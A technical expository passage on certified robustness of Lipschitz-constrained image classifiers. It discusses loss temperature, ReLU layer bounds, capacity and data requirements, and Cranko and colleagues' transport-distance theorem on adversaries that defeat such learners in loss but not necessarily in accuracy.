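Multiplying a finished network's scores by a constant leaves its certified radii unchanged. Training under a different constant does change them, because the loss then rewards a different boundary. Chiron and colleagues write the loss in terms of (z − ξy)/τ, where z is the list of scores, y marks the right class, τ is a divisor and ξ an offset that handicaps the right class, so that it must lead by more before the loss becomes small. Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as letting the network have a Lipschitz constant 1/τ times as large. They therefore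 drop τ and adjust K. (Béthune and colleagues multiply by their temperature instead of dividing, so their high temperatures correspond to a large K here.)

The small example has no trade-off, because for every K the K-Lipschitz score with the lowest loss is Kx, which keeps the boundary at 0 and the certified radii the same. Now suppose that 5 per cent of class −1 sits at x = 5, on the far side of class +1.

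- With a very small K, the loss depends almost entirely on the mean signed certificate. Bending the score far enough down to get these few inputs right would cost more on class +1 than it gains, so the only boundary stays close to 0. Accuracy is 97.5 per cent, and about 49 per cent of all inputs are correct with a certified radius of at least 2.
- With a very large K, errors dominate the loss and training adds a second boundary near 4. Accuracy rises to 100 per cent. The certified share at radius 2 drops to about 24 per cent, because every input of class +1 now lies within 2 of a boundary.

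The networks in the table follow this pattern from K = 4 upwards. But accuracy and certified accuracy both rise between K = 1 and K = 4, so a designer who fixes K at 1 without adjusting the loss can get lower values of both.

LiST, the training method of Chiron and colleagues, chooses K automatically. After each pass through the training data, it finds the number T to divide the scores by so that the network's confidence best fits its results on held-out images. It then divides K by T and continues training. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1, so K falls. From starting values between 0.01 and 10, K settled at about 35 on CIFAR-10, within a range of 3 per cent. The network's 18 constrained layers share this constant equally, so each may stretch distances by a factor of up to about 1.22.

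A well-calibrated network isn't necessarily robust. At this setting, accuracy was 86.6 per cent and the certified share at 36/255 was 34.5 per cent, on average over three runs. A separate experiment with apparently the same settings gave a certified share of only 25.8 per cent. Raising the offset ξ from 0 to 3 increased the certified share to 63.1 per cent and reduced accuracy to 76.9 per cent.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found an even starker contrast between two settings of the loss on one network design. One setting gave 93.2 per cent accuracy but certified no images at a radius of 36/255, while the other gave 76.8 per cent accuracy and certified 61.7 per cent. The design can therefore reach either high accuracy on new images or fairly good certificates, but no setting they tried gave both.

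### Layer bounds and the absolute value function

Part of the gap between these results and the limit set by class separation used to come from how designers calculated K. Huster and colleagues prove that a ReLU network needs a layer product of at least 2 in the maximum norm to represent |x|. Their proof uses a quantity they call intrinsic variability. For a function of one variable, it is the total amount the slope changes from left to right, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends. The function |x| has an intrinsic variability of 4, since its slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end.

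1. A straight line with slope w has intrinsic variability 2|w|, because its slope never changes and counts once at each end. The input x itself therefore starts at 2.
2. A linear layer forms weighted sums, and the intrinsic variability of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the parts' values, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the maximum norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. A layer with constant K₁ can thus multiply the largest intrinsic variability by at most K₁.
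3. ReLU never increases it. Where the function dips below zero, ReLU replaces the dip with a flat stretch, and going from a negative slope to zero and on to a positive slope takes no more change than the original dip did. Where the function stays below zero all the way to one end, the slope at that end disappears, and one jump of the same size takes its place.
4. A network whose layer constants multiply to K therefore has an intrinsic variability of at most 2K. Reaching 4 requires K ≥ 2.

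For the small example's score f(x) = x, the intrinsic variability is 2 and the layer product can be exactly 1, so the certificates can equal the true distances to the boundary. The signed distance function that separates the 40 alternating points of Béthune and colleagues changes direction 38 times, and its slope changes by 2 each time. Adding the two end slopes gives an intrinsic variability of 78, so any ReLU network that computes this function has a layer product of at least 39. Certificates calculated from that product are at most one thirty-ninth of the true distances. A function that oscillates forever, such as sin x, has infinite intrinsic variability, although it is also 1-Lipschitz.

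Huster and colleagues also claim the limit for the Euclidean norm, but their argument fails because it assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its constant in the maximum norm. A single column of two ones is a counterexample, since its spectral norm is √2 and its constant in the maximum norm is 1.

Designers got around the problem by replacing ReLU. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019), Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. The most common version sorts pairs, with the larger number first. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. To compute |x|, a network can form the pair x/√2 and −x/√2, sort it, subtract the second number from the first and divide by √2. Both linear steps have a spectral norm of 1, so the layer product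 is also 1.

Hu and colleagues use the absolute value as the activation for three quarters of the numbers in each layer. They show that sorting a pair is the same as rotating it by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. The exact form of a length-preserving activation seems to matter little, since replacing pair-sorting with theirs in their CIFAR-10 tests raised the certified share at a radius of 36/255 only from 72.7 to 73.2 per cent.

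### How much capacity a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke proved a lower bound of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose that the labels contain some noise and that a network with p parameters fits n examples, each made up of d numbers, more closely than the noise warrants. Under certain conditions on the data and the network, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

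√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors and with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. About n parameters can be enough to fit the examples at all, but the bound on the constant is then of the order of √d. Bringing it down to a modest fixed size takes about nd parameters.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, which is less than the 256 and 512 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 networks in the first table. For ImageNet it is about 190 billion, almost a hundred times the size of the largest network in that table. The comparison is very rough, because the law leaves out constant factors and photographs probably vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Still, it suggests that size should matter more on ImageNet, and the results of Hu and colleagues are consistent with this. On 400 of the ImageNet categories, making a 32-layer network four times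 as wide raised the certified share at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent. The certified share rose from 71.2 to 73.2 per cent at radius 36/255 but fell from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent at 108/255.

Networks of this size had been hard to train, because keeping the matrices orthogonal took a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues use manifold optimisation. Its exact update would be slow to calculate, but the training steps are small enough for a short approximation. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. In place of convolutions, which usually combine neighbouring parts of an image, they shift a quarter of the numbers in each layer by one position. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's opposite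 edges joined, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

Prach and Lampert tested whether limited capacity was the obstacle on CIFAR-10. They trained two 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes through the training images, with a loss that penalized small margins. One, a plain fully connected network, reached nearly 100% certified accuracy on the training images at radius 1, so networks of this type are already large enough to fit 50,000 images robustly. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, though they expect much larger datasets to require larger networks.

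### How much data robust learning needs

Prach and Lampert instead blame a shortage of data. They prove that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning, even when a perfectly robust classifier exists. In their construction, each input consists of d numbers. The first d − 1 are random signs, +1 or −1, and an arbitrary fixed rule assigns a label to each pattern of signs. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny amount δ.

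Ordinary learning is trivial here, since the sign of the last number is the label. But an adversary with a budget of δ can set that number to zero, and the learner then needs the rule that assigns labels to the patterns of signs in the other numbers. Someone who knows the rule can withstand any change shorter than 1, because such a change cannot reverse a sign in the pattern. A learner that has seen only the training set can do no better than guess on the patterns missing from it, on average over all possible rules. With 50,000 training examples, 23 numbers per input are enough to make the learner fail, because the training set then covers at most 1.2 per cent of the about 4.2 million patterns, which puts average robust accuracy below 51 per cent.

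Prach and Lampert also give an upper limit on the number of training examples needed. If some classifier is robust to changes of size δ in the maximum norm, then copying the label of the nearest training example achieves 99 per cent robust accuracy at size δ/2, given 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples (⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up). With the separation that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the limit is 37 · 10³⁰⁷² images.

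Natural images don't have arbitrary labels, so neither number predicts what CIFAR-10 requires. Prach and Lampert tested whether real images resemble the construction by splitting the CIFAR-10 data into directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 strongest directions leaves only 2 per cent of the variation. An ordinary network trained on this remainder still classified 85 per cent of the test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9 per cent. The 16 strongest directions contain 72 per cent of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on them classified only 43 per cent of the test images correctly. Much of the information that makes CIFAR-10 easy for ordinary networks is therefore faint enough for an adversary to erase.

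They also trained on subsets of different sizes, with more passes through the smaller ones to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to the certified share at 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, since the share cannot exceed 100 per cent, and that gain is already shrinking on MNIST.

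The results with generated images in the first table are similar. Adding these images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network raised its certified share on CIFAR-10 from 73.2 to 79.2 per cent at 36/255 and from 43.3 to 54.9 per cent at 108/255. Doubling the network's size then raised the share at all three radii. These gains draw on more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, because, according to Prach and Lampert, the team that produced the extra images filtered them with a model trained on 940 million others.

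## An adversary that brings the two classes together

Neither more data nor better training helps a Lipschitz network against an adversary who can move the whole population of inputs far enough, though either may yet raise the radii that such networks certify. Cranko and colleagues prove that if the transport distance between the two classes is small after the attack, even the best K-Lipschitz score has a loss close to that of always predicting 50 per cent. An earlier version of the same paper, *Monge beats Bayes* (Cranko, Menon and colleagues, 2018), contains much of the detail.

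### When a learner counts as defeated

The result concerns the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For an input with label y and score v, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·v)), with natural logarithms. A score of v assigns class +1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−v)), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. A score of 0 assigns each class a probability of 50 per cent, so its loss is log 2, about 0.693, whatever the label. In the small example, the best 1-Lipschitz score is f(x) = x, and its average loss without an attack is 0.145, or 21 per cent of log 2.

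The adversary has a set of maps. Each map a turns an input x into another input a(x) and leaves the label alone. The learner picks a score h from its class of scores, and the adversarial loss is the best it can achieve:

the minimum over h of the average, over all examples, of the maximum over a of ℓ(y, h(a(x))),

where ℓ is the loss. Cranko and colleagues call the class of scores ε-defeated if the adversarial loss is at least (1 − ε) times the loss of always saying 50 per cent. With ε = 0.1 and logistic loss, defeat means that no score in the class gets below 0.624.

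Because the maximum in this definition is taken after the learner has chosen h and separately for each example, the adversary can tailor its perturbation to both. The proof uses a weaker adversary, which fixes a single map before training and applies it to every input without looking at the label. The learner may know this map and train on any number of transformed examples, so the proof also covers the usual remedy of training on attacked data.

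An adversary without any limit wins trivially by sending every input to the same point. The theorem is about how much less is enough.

### The argument for logistic loss

Suppose the two classes are equally common and every score the learner can use is K-Lipschitz. Let W1′ be the transport distance between the classes after the attack.

1. The function log(1 + exp(−z)) is convex. At z = 0 it has value log 2 and slope −1/2, and a convex function never falls below its tangent, so log(1 + exp(−z)) ≥ log 2 − z/2 for every z.
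2. Put z = y·h(a(x)) and average over all examples. The average of y·h(a(x)) is half the difference between the mean scores of the two classes after the attack. The average loss is therefore at least log 2 minus a quarter of that difference.
3. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the difference is at most K·W1′.

So every available score has

average loss ≥ log 2 − (K/4) · W1′,

and the class is ε-defeated whenever

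W1′ ≤ 4ε · log 2 / K.

For K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.277. In the small example, the adversary can reduce the transport distance from 4 to this value by multiplying every input by a factor λ, which scales all distances by λ. The required factor is 0.277/4, or 0.069. The inputs of class +1 then lie between 0.069 and 0.208, and those of class −1 lie between −0.208 and −0.069. The table shows how the learner's loss grows as λ decreases, with both losses given as percentages of log 2.

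| λ | Remaining W1 | Average movement | Loss guaranteed by the bound | Actual loss of the best 1-Lipschitz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 27.9 | 46.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 71.1 | 74.2 |
| 0.139 | 0.555 | 1.72 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| 0.069 | 0.277 | 1.86 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

Shrinking destroys no information. A learner free to use K = 14.4 could multiply the shrunken inputs by 14.4 and be back where it started. What defeats the learner is the combination of the shrinking with the limit on K: to a 1-Lipschitz score, inputs 0.277 apart can differ by at most 0.277, and the logistic loss treats so small a difference as near-ignorance. (The score f(x) = x still has the right sign on every shrunken input, so this is a defeat in loss and not in accuracy.)

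### How sharp the bound is

In the example, the true threshold for ε = 0.1 is a remaining transport distance of 0.289, 4 per cent above the bound's 0.277. The two values are close because small transport distances keep the scores small here, and the tangent is very close to the loss when scores are small.

A calculation by Béthune and colleagues confirms the constant independently. For 1-Lipschitz scores with no adversary, where their temperature τ plays the role of K, they find that as τ goes to zero,

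(4/τ) · (best average loss − log 2) → −W1(P, N).

For small K, the best loss is therefore approximately log 2 − (K/4)·W1. This matches the lower bound above, so the factor 1/4 in that bound cannot be made smaller.

The lower bound needed only the easy half of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the half that follows from pairing up the inputs. Sharpness needs the harder half, that some 1-Lipschitz function really has class means W1 apart. Thickstun, in *Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality*, gives a short proof. It begins with two functions, f and g, that satisfy f(x) + g(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. A general duality theorem for optimisation problems shows that W1 is the largest possible value of the mean of f over P plus the mean of g over N. The remaining task is to replace the two functions by a single Lipschitz one, and the choice is

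κ(x) = the smallest value, over all points u, of ‖x − u‖ − g(u).

Strictly, κ(x) is the greatest lower bound, in case no u attains the smallest value. Moving x by some distance changes ‖x − u‖ by at most that distance for every u, so κ is 1-Lipschitz. The constraint on f and g gives κ(x) ≥ f(x), and taking u = x gives κ(x) ≤ −g(x). The mean of κ over P minus its mean over N is therefore at least the mean of f over P plus the mean of g over N. We can choose f and g to make that sum as close to W1 as we like, so we can also make the difference between the means of κ as close to W1 as we like.

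A small remaining transport distance is sufficient to defeat the classifier but not necessary. The 40 alternating points of Béthune and colleagues have a transport distance of 3, so with K = 1 the lower bound on the loss is log 2 − 0.75, which is negative and therefore uninformative. But 38 of the points form neighbouring pairs of opposite class at distance 1, and a 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 1 within each pair. The loss on a pair is lowest when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, each with the right sign. The average loss is therefore at least 65 per cent of log 2 before an adversary moves any points. An adversary could exploit this by interleaving the classes instead of merging them, and might then need less movement than the theorem suggests.

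### Other losses, classifiers and costs

The connection between transport distance and classification is older than this theorem. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, studied the largest gap between the means of two distributions over a given set of functions. Different sets give different distances:

- With 1-Lipschitz functions, the gap is the transport distance W1.
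- With functions whose absolute value never exceeds 1, it is the total variation distance, which measures how much probability the two distributions fail to share.
- With the unit ball of a kernel space (a set of functions that are linear in a transformed version of the input), it is the maximum mean discrepancy.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that if the loss is linear in the score, each of these distances is minus the lowest average loss that a classifier restricted to the corresponding functions can achieve. Practical losses are not linear, so step 1 uses a tangent, which gives an inequality instead of an equation.

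They also show that the smoothness of a suitable classifier is inversely related to the distance between the classes. For Lipschitz scores, one half of this follows from the class means. If a score is at least 1 on class +1 and at most −1 on class −1, its class means are at least 2 apart, so K must be at least 2/W1. After the attack in the small example, this bound gives K ≥ 7.2, but K must actually be at least 14.4 because the closest shrunken inputs from opposite classes are 0.139 apart.

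The theorem of Cranko and colleagues covers all proper losses. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability minimises the expected loss by stating it. Logistic loss is proper, and so is the square loss, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. Classifiers produce scores, so a function called the link is needed to translate between scores and probabilities. Each proper loss has its own canonical link. For logistic loss, this is the inverse of the formula 1/(1 + exp(−v)) used above, and it converts probabilities to scores.

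With the canonical link, and with no loss for a fully confident correct forecast, every proper loss satisfies

ℓ(y, v) ≥ ℓ° − y·v/2,

where ℓ° is the loss of saying 50 per cent. The rest of the argument goes through with ℓ° in place of log 2. The sufficient condition becomes W1′ ≤ 4εℓ°/K. For the square loss with its canonical link, the loss of a score v is (1 − y·v)²/4, so ℓ° = 1/4 and the small example requires a remaining transport distance of 0.1.

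Whichever canonical loss the learner uses, the adversary tries to make the largest gap between class means as small as possible. It can do this without knowing the loss, but it needs ℓ°, or a lower limit on ℓ°, to know when to stop. An adversary who knows only that the learner will use either logistic or square loss can aim for 0.1 and be sure of succeeding against either, even if the learner chooses between them during training.

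With another link, the adversary also needs to know how steeply the canonical score can change with the learner's own score. If the learner combines the square loss with the logistic formula for probabilities, that slope is at most 1/2, and a remaining transport distance of 0.2 is enough.

Transport costs need not be distances either. Cranko and colleagues allow any cost c(x, x′) for matching x with x′, provided that no available score can differ between the two inputs by more than K·c(x, x′). They then define the cost that remains after applying a map a as

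C(a, P, N) = the smallest average of c(a(x), a(x′)) over all couplings of P and N.

A set of maps is δ-Monge efficient if it contains a map that brings this cost down to δ. It is strongly Monge efficient if it contains such a map for every δ > 0. When c is the ordinary distance, C(a, P, N) is W1′.

Costs may be infinite, so the theorem also covers scores with jumps. Suppose the learner in the small example may use scores that jump by any amount at 0 but have slope at most 1 elsewhere. The cost between inputs on opposite sides of 0 is then infinite. Shrinking the classes leaves them on opposite sides, so the remaining cost is still infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is correct, because the learner can still separate the classes by assigning a score of 100 to every positive input and −100 to every negative one. To defeat this learner, the adversary has to push inputs across 0.

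Unequal classes cause more trouble. If 90 per cent of examples belong to class +1, a learner can ignore the input and always give that class a probability of 90 per cent. Its average logistic loss is then 0.325, or 47 per cent of log 2. The adversary cannot change a constant score by mapping the inputs elsewhere, so if that score is available to the learner, no adversary that leaves the labels unchanged can achieve ε-defeat for any ε below 0.53. The measure of defeat compares the learner with a forecast of 50 per cent, which is a sensible baseline only when the classes are about equally common. Cranko and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary cannot alter the class frequencies and call this a potential difficulty.

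### A factor of two

The printed corollary for equally common classes has the same constant as the derivation above, but the main theorem for Lipschitz classifiers appears to require too little of the adversary. In the same situation, the theorem would allow a remaining transport distance of 8ε·log 2/K, twice the distance derived above.

The small example rules out the larger value, which would be 0.555 with K = 1 and ε = 0.1. At that distance, f(x) = x has a loss of 0.565, well below the 0.624 required for defeat. At a distance of 0.277, its loss is 0.626, just above that threshold.

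The error is in a step of the proof that rewrites a weighted difference between class means. The printed equation gives only half of that difference. With this corrected, the adversary must bring the classes twice as close as the main theorem states. The argument's logic and its dependence on ε and K stay the same.

### How far the inputs must move

Transport distance obeys the triangle inequality. Going from P to N directly is never longer than going from P to the attacked version of P, from there to the attacked version of N, and from there to N. The first leg is at most the average movement of class +1, because moving each input to where the adversary puts it is one possible transport plan. Likewise, the last leg is at most the average movement of class −1. The two average movements therefore add up to at least W1 − W1′. With equally common classes,

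average movement ≥ (W1 − W1′)/2.

In the small example, an adversary must move inputs by at least 1.86 on average to reduce the transport distance from 4 to 0.277. Shrinking the inputs towards 0 achieves this minimum, because it moves each input x by 0.931·|x|, and |x| averages 2.

For images, the required movement is large by the standards of adversarial testing. Huster and colleagues found that 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so the transport distance between a typical pair of classes is at least about 4.35. Reducing that distance to 0.277 requires an average movement of at least 2.04, more than 14 times the usual test radius of 36/255. The true figure is probably higher, because an optimal plan cannot match every image with its nearest neighbour.

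A larger K makes the adversary's task harder, since W1′ has to be smaller. Cranko and colleagues call this surprising, because classical learning theory favours smoother functions, and here a smoother learner is easier to defeat. They suggest that deep networks may have an advantage here, because they typically have larger Lipschitz constants. But increasing K soon adds little to how far the adversary must move the data. With K = 10, the adversary in the small example must reduce W1′ to 0.028, but the average movement rises only from 1.86 to 1.99. The average movement never exceeds 2, half the original transport distance, however large K is.

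The K in the theorem is the Lipschitz constant of the scores as they enter the loss, including any temperature. So the nominally 1-Lipschitz networks that Béthune and colleagues trained with τ = 8 have K = 8, and those trained with τ = 0.25 have K = 0.25. In the small example, the adversary would need to move inputs by an average of 1.98 for K = 8 and 1.45 for K = 0.25. With K below 0.069, the learner is 0.1-defeated before the adversary does anything, because its scores on the original inputs are too close to zero.

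A Lipschitz constraint does limit how much damage such an adversary can do with a given budget. The logistic loss changes by at most 1 when the score changes by 1, so if a map moves inputs by m on average, the average loss of a K-Lipschitz score rises by at most K·m. To defeat every 1-Lipschitz score in the small example, the adversary must raise the loss of f(x) = x from 0.145 to 0.624, which takes an average movement of at least 0.48. The smallest budget that defeats every such score therefore lies between 0.48 and 1.86. In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2021) work out when guarding against all distributions within a given transport distance of the data is equivalent to training with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant.

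### Mixing inputs towards a fixed point

The shrinking map in the small example belongs to a family that works for any two classes. Choose a point x* and replace every input x by

a(x) = λ·x + (1 − λ)·x*,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Every input moves along a straight line towards x*, and the distance between any two inputs is multiplied by λ. Hence W1′ = λ·W1, and the adversary achieves any desired δ by choosing λ ≤ δ/W1. In the terms of the theorem, the set of all such maps is strongly Monge efficient for every choice of x*. Cranko and colleagues derived the family from mixup, a training method that blends randomly chosen pairs of examples, and also used it in their own small experiments.

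The choice of x* does not change the remaining transport distance, but it does change how far the adversary has to move the inputs on average. In the small example, any target between −1 and 1 requires the same average movement as 0, because every input then moves towards the other class. A target of 3 raises the average movement from 1.86 to 2.79, because class −1 has to move all the way across and class +1 moves away from class −1.

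In more than one dimension, mixing towards even the best target can move inputs further than necessary. Add a second coordinate to the small example, uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 in both classes and independent of the first. The transport distance is still 4, because each input can be matched with one that has the same second coordinate. Mixing towards the origin shrinks both coordinates, and reaching a remaining distance of 0.277 now takes an average movement of about 5.2. An adversary who shrinks only the first coordinate reaches the same distance with an average movement of 1.86. Images have thousands of coordinates, many of which do little to separate the classes, so mixing towards one image is likely to require far more movement than the lower limit from the triangle inequality.

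Cranko and colleagues also consider a separate target for each class, x⁺ and x⁻. As the mixing becomes stronger, the remaining transport distance approaches the distance between the two targets. Common attacks move each input a short way in the direction that raises its loss most. Cranko and colleagues argue informally that these attacks roughly approximate the adversary that mixes the classes, because they tend to bring the two classes closer together.

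If each target must be a possible input of its own class, this adversary defeats the learner only when the classes come very close somewhere. In the small example, the nearest possible targets are 1 and −1. Moving every input to its own class's target leaves a transport distance of 2 and a loss of 0.313, or 45 per cent of log 2. Common attacks therefore resemble this adversary only in the direction they move inputs. With the small budgets usual in practice, they may stop long before the classes are close enough for the theorem to apply.

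### Repeating a weak contraction

Cranko and colleagues also show that an adversary with only one nearly harmless map can win by applying it enough times. They prove this for kernel machines, classifiers whose score is a linear function of a transformed input Φ(x), which may have infinitely many entries. If the weight vector has length at most K, the score is K-Lipschitz with respect to the feature distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖, so that distance serves as the transport cost.

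Suppose that the adversary has a map a that shortens every feature distance by at least a fraction η:

‖Φ(a(x)) − Φ(a(x′))‖ ≤ (1 − η) · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ for all x and x′.

The fraction can be tiny. One application multiplies the transport distance by at most 1 − η, and J applications multiply it by at most (1 − η)^J. To get down to δ from a starting distance W, it is enough that

J ≥ log(W/δ) / log(1/(1 − η)).

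Since log(1/(1 − η)) is at least η, the simpler condition J ≥ (1/η)·log(W/δ) also suffices. The number of repetitions grows only logarithmically with the required precision but is inversely proportional to the strength of a single step.

The small example fits this description if Φ(x) = x. A map that multiplies every input by 0.99 has η = 0.01, and its first application moves inputs by 0.02 on average. After 266 applications, the remaining transport distance is below 0.277. The simpler condition gives 267 applications.

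Cranko and colleagues describe the result as a negative form of boosting. Boosting combines many classifiers, each slightly better than guessing, into one that is as accurate as desired. The adversary similarly combines many weak maps into one that does as much damage as desired.

Splitting the attack into small steps does not help an adversary whose budget limits the total movement, because the triangle inequality applies to the combined map. In the small example, 266 applications move the inputs by 1.86 on average, the same as a single strong contraction. The theorem matters when the limit applies to each step separately, for instance if a defender compares each changed input only with the version just before it and never with the original.

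The requirement that every pair of inputs come closer by the same fraction is also hard to meet with the widely used Gaussian kernel, because its feature distance grows with the ordinary distance only up to a ceiling of √2. Two inputs that are far apart stay almost √2 apart in feature space even after moving closer together. With a kernel of width 1, multiplying the inputs of the small example by 0.99 reduces the feature distance between −3 and 3 by about three parts in a billion, so η can be no larger than that. The formula then gives roughly 500 million repetitions, although 266 are enough because the feature distance never exceeds the ordinary distance. If inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, no fixed η above zero works for this map, so the theorem does not cover it.

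## Whether a high loss means wrong answers

A learner whose loss stays near log 2 does little better than one that always forecasts 50 per cent, yet it may still label every input correctly. A learner suffers defeat in loss if its best attainable loss is close to that of the 50 per cent forecast, and defeat in accuracy if its labels are wrong about as often as guesses would be.

The theorem of Cranko and colleagues proves defeat in loss. They go further in describing it, and write that the learner ends up with "an extremely poorly accurate predictor". In support, they point out that minimising a proper loss gives guarantees on accuracy. It does, but the guarantee runs in one direction only. A wrongly labelled example has a logistic loss of at least log 2, and no example has a negative loss, so

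share of wrong labels ≤ average loss / log 2.

In the small example without an attack, the loss of 0.145 means that at most 21 per cent of answers can be wrong, and in fact none are. With a loss close to log 2, nearly 100 per cent could be wrong. A loss that high guarantees almost no accuracy, but the learner may still make no errors.

### Shrinking leaves every label right

Suppose the adversary multiplies every input of the small example by 0.1. Class +1 now lies between 0.1 and 0.3, class −1 lies between −0.3 and −0.1, and the transport distance between them is 0.4. The theorem implies that every 1-Lipschitz score has a loss of at least 0.593. The score f(x) = x labels every input correctly, but its loss is 0.599, or 86 per cent of log 2, because it gives the true class a probability of only 52.5 to 57.4 per cent.

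A smaller factor brings the loss closer to log 2, but accuracy stays at 100 per cent for every factor above zero. It drops to 50 per cent only at zero, where all inputs coincide. This also holds beyond the small example. Béthune and colleagues prove that if two classes are any positive distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network labels both without error, and mixing all inputs towards a fixed point keeps such classes apart.

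The high loss does indicate that a little noise could now change the answers. Shrinking the inputs reduced the certified radii of f(x) = x from 1–3 to 0.1–0.3. Rounding the shrunken inputs to whole numbers would turn them all into 0 and erase the difference between the classes.

### Errors that retraining removes and errors that it cannot

An adversary attacking a trained classifier can cause errors without merging the classes. In the small example, mixing towards 3 with λ = 0.4 places class −1 between 0.6 and 1.4 and class +1 between 2.2 and 3. Every input is then positive, so f(x) = x assigns all of them to class +1. The average movement is 1.8, the same as for shrinking by a factor of 0.1.

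| Attack | Average movement | Score | Loss | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink towards 0, λ = 0.1 | 1.8 | x | 0.599 | none |
| Mix towards 3, λ = 0.4 | 1.8 | x | 0.696 | 50% |
| Mix towards 3, λ = 0.4 | 1.8 | x − 1.8 | 0.377 | none |
| Replace x by its absolute value | 2 | any | at least 0.693 | 50% |

In the third row, the learner has seen the attacked data and moved its threshold to 1.8, which removes every error. The theorem concerns learners who can adapt in this way. By the theorem's measure, shrinking inputs towards 0 does more damage than the other attack that moves inputs by 1.8, but it causes no errors even if the learner never adapts.

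No learner can recover the labels after the attack in the last row. The attack leaves class +1 in place and reflects class −1 onto it, so every attacked input is equally likely to come from either class. Wrong labels become unavoidable only when an attack makes the classes overlap at least partly. An attack that maps different inputs to different outputs, such as shrinking, cannot create this overlap.

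### A small constant defeats the learner by itself

A learner can be defeated in loss without an attack. If K = 0.069, the best score in the small example is 0.069x, which gives the true class a probability of between 51.7 and 55.2 per cent. Its loss is 90.4 per cent of log 2, so the learner is 0.1-defeated on clean data by Cranko and colleagues' definition. But the score still labels every input correctly, and its certified radii are between 1 and 3, the same as for f(x) = x.

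An adversary who multiplies the inputs by 0.069 produces the same scores, and hence the same loss, for a learner with K = 1. The certified radii are then only 0.069 to 0.207. We therefore cannot tell from the loss whether the scale of the scores has changed harmlessly or an attack has pushed the inputs almost to the boundary.

### The reply about lowering K

The theorem seems to count against Lipschitz constraints, because the adversary is sure to defeat the classifier once the remaining transport distance is at most 4εℓ°/K, and this threshold grows as K falls. Cranko and colleagues call this conclusion too simplistic. Their reply uses a version of the logistic loss in which a 50 per cent forecast has loss 1 and a change of 1 in the score changes the loss by at most 1. Both properties hold if the logarithm and the exponential have base 2.

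1. An attack that moves every input by at most 1 raises the loss of a K-Lipschitz score by at most K. (Cranko and colleagues leave the size of the movement out of their formula, and 1 is the value that fits it.)
2. Suppose that training achieves K ≤ (1 − clean loss)/2. Rearranging gives clean loss + K ≤ 1 − K, so the loss under attack is at most 1 − K.
3. Defeat requires a loss of at least 1 − ε, so the adversary can only succeed for ε ≥ K.
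4. For ε = K, the sufficient remaining distance is 4ε/K = 4, which no longer depends on K.

The algebra is correct, but K drops out only because the last step sets ε equal to K. With that choice, as K falls, the adversary has to bring the loss closer to that of the 50 per cent forecast to count as successful. If ε stays fixed, halving K still doubles the remaining distance that is small enough to guarantee success.

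The condition in step 2 is also hard to meet. Cranko and colleagues say that reducing both the clean loss and K is not hard for deep networks, but the two goals conflict when K is small. The clean loss is at least 1 − K·W1/4, where W1 is the transport distance before the attack. This follows from the same tangent argument that proves the theorem. The clean loss can therefore be as low as 1 − 2K only if W1 is at least 8. In the small example W1 is 4, so no value of K meets the condition.

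Stretching the example fourfold raises W1 to 16, and K = 0.2 then works, with a clean loss of 0.425. An adversary can defeat this learner in loss at ε = 0.2 by bringing the classes within a transport distance of 4. With K = 0.1 and the same ε, a distance of 8 is enough, so lowering K makes defeat in loss easier here.

Dividing all the scores by a constant to lower K changes neither the answers nor the certified radii, so the adversary can cause a higher loss but no additional wrong answers. Lowering K during training, however, can change which boundary the learner chooses.

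### Temperature and the choice of boundary

Chiron and colleagues measured how confidence and accuracy vary with K on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of their networks and the average probability assigned to the predicted class, calculated by adding their signed calibration error to the accuracy.

| K | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 64.7% |
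| 16 | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 94.1% |

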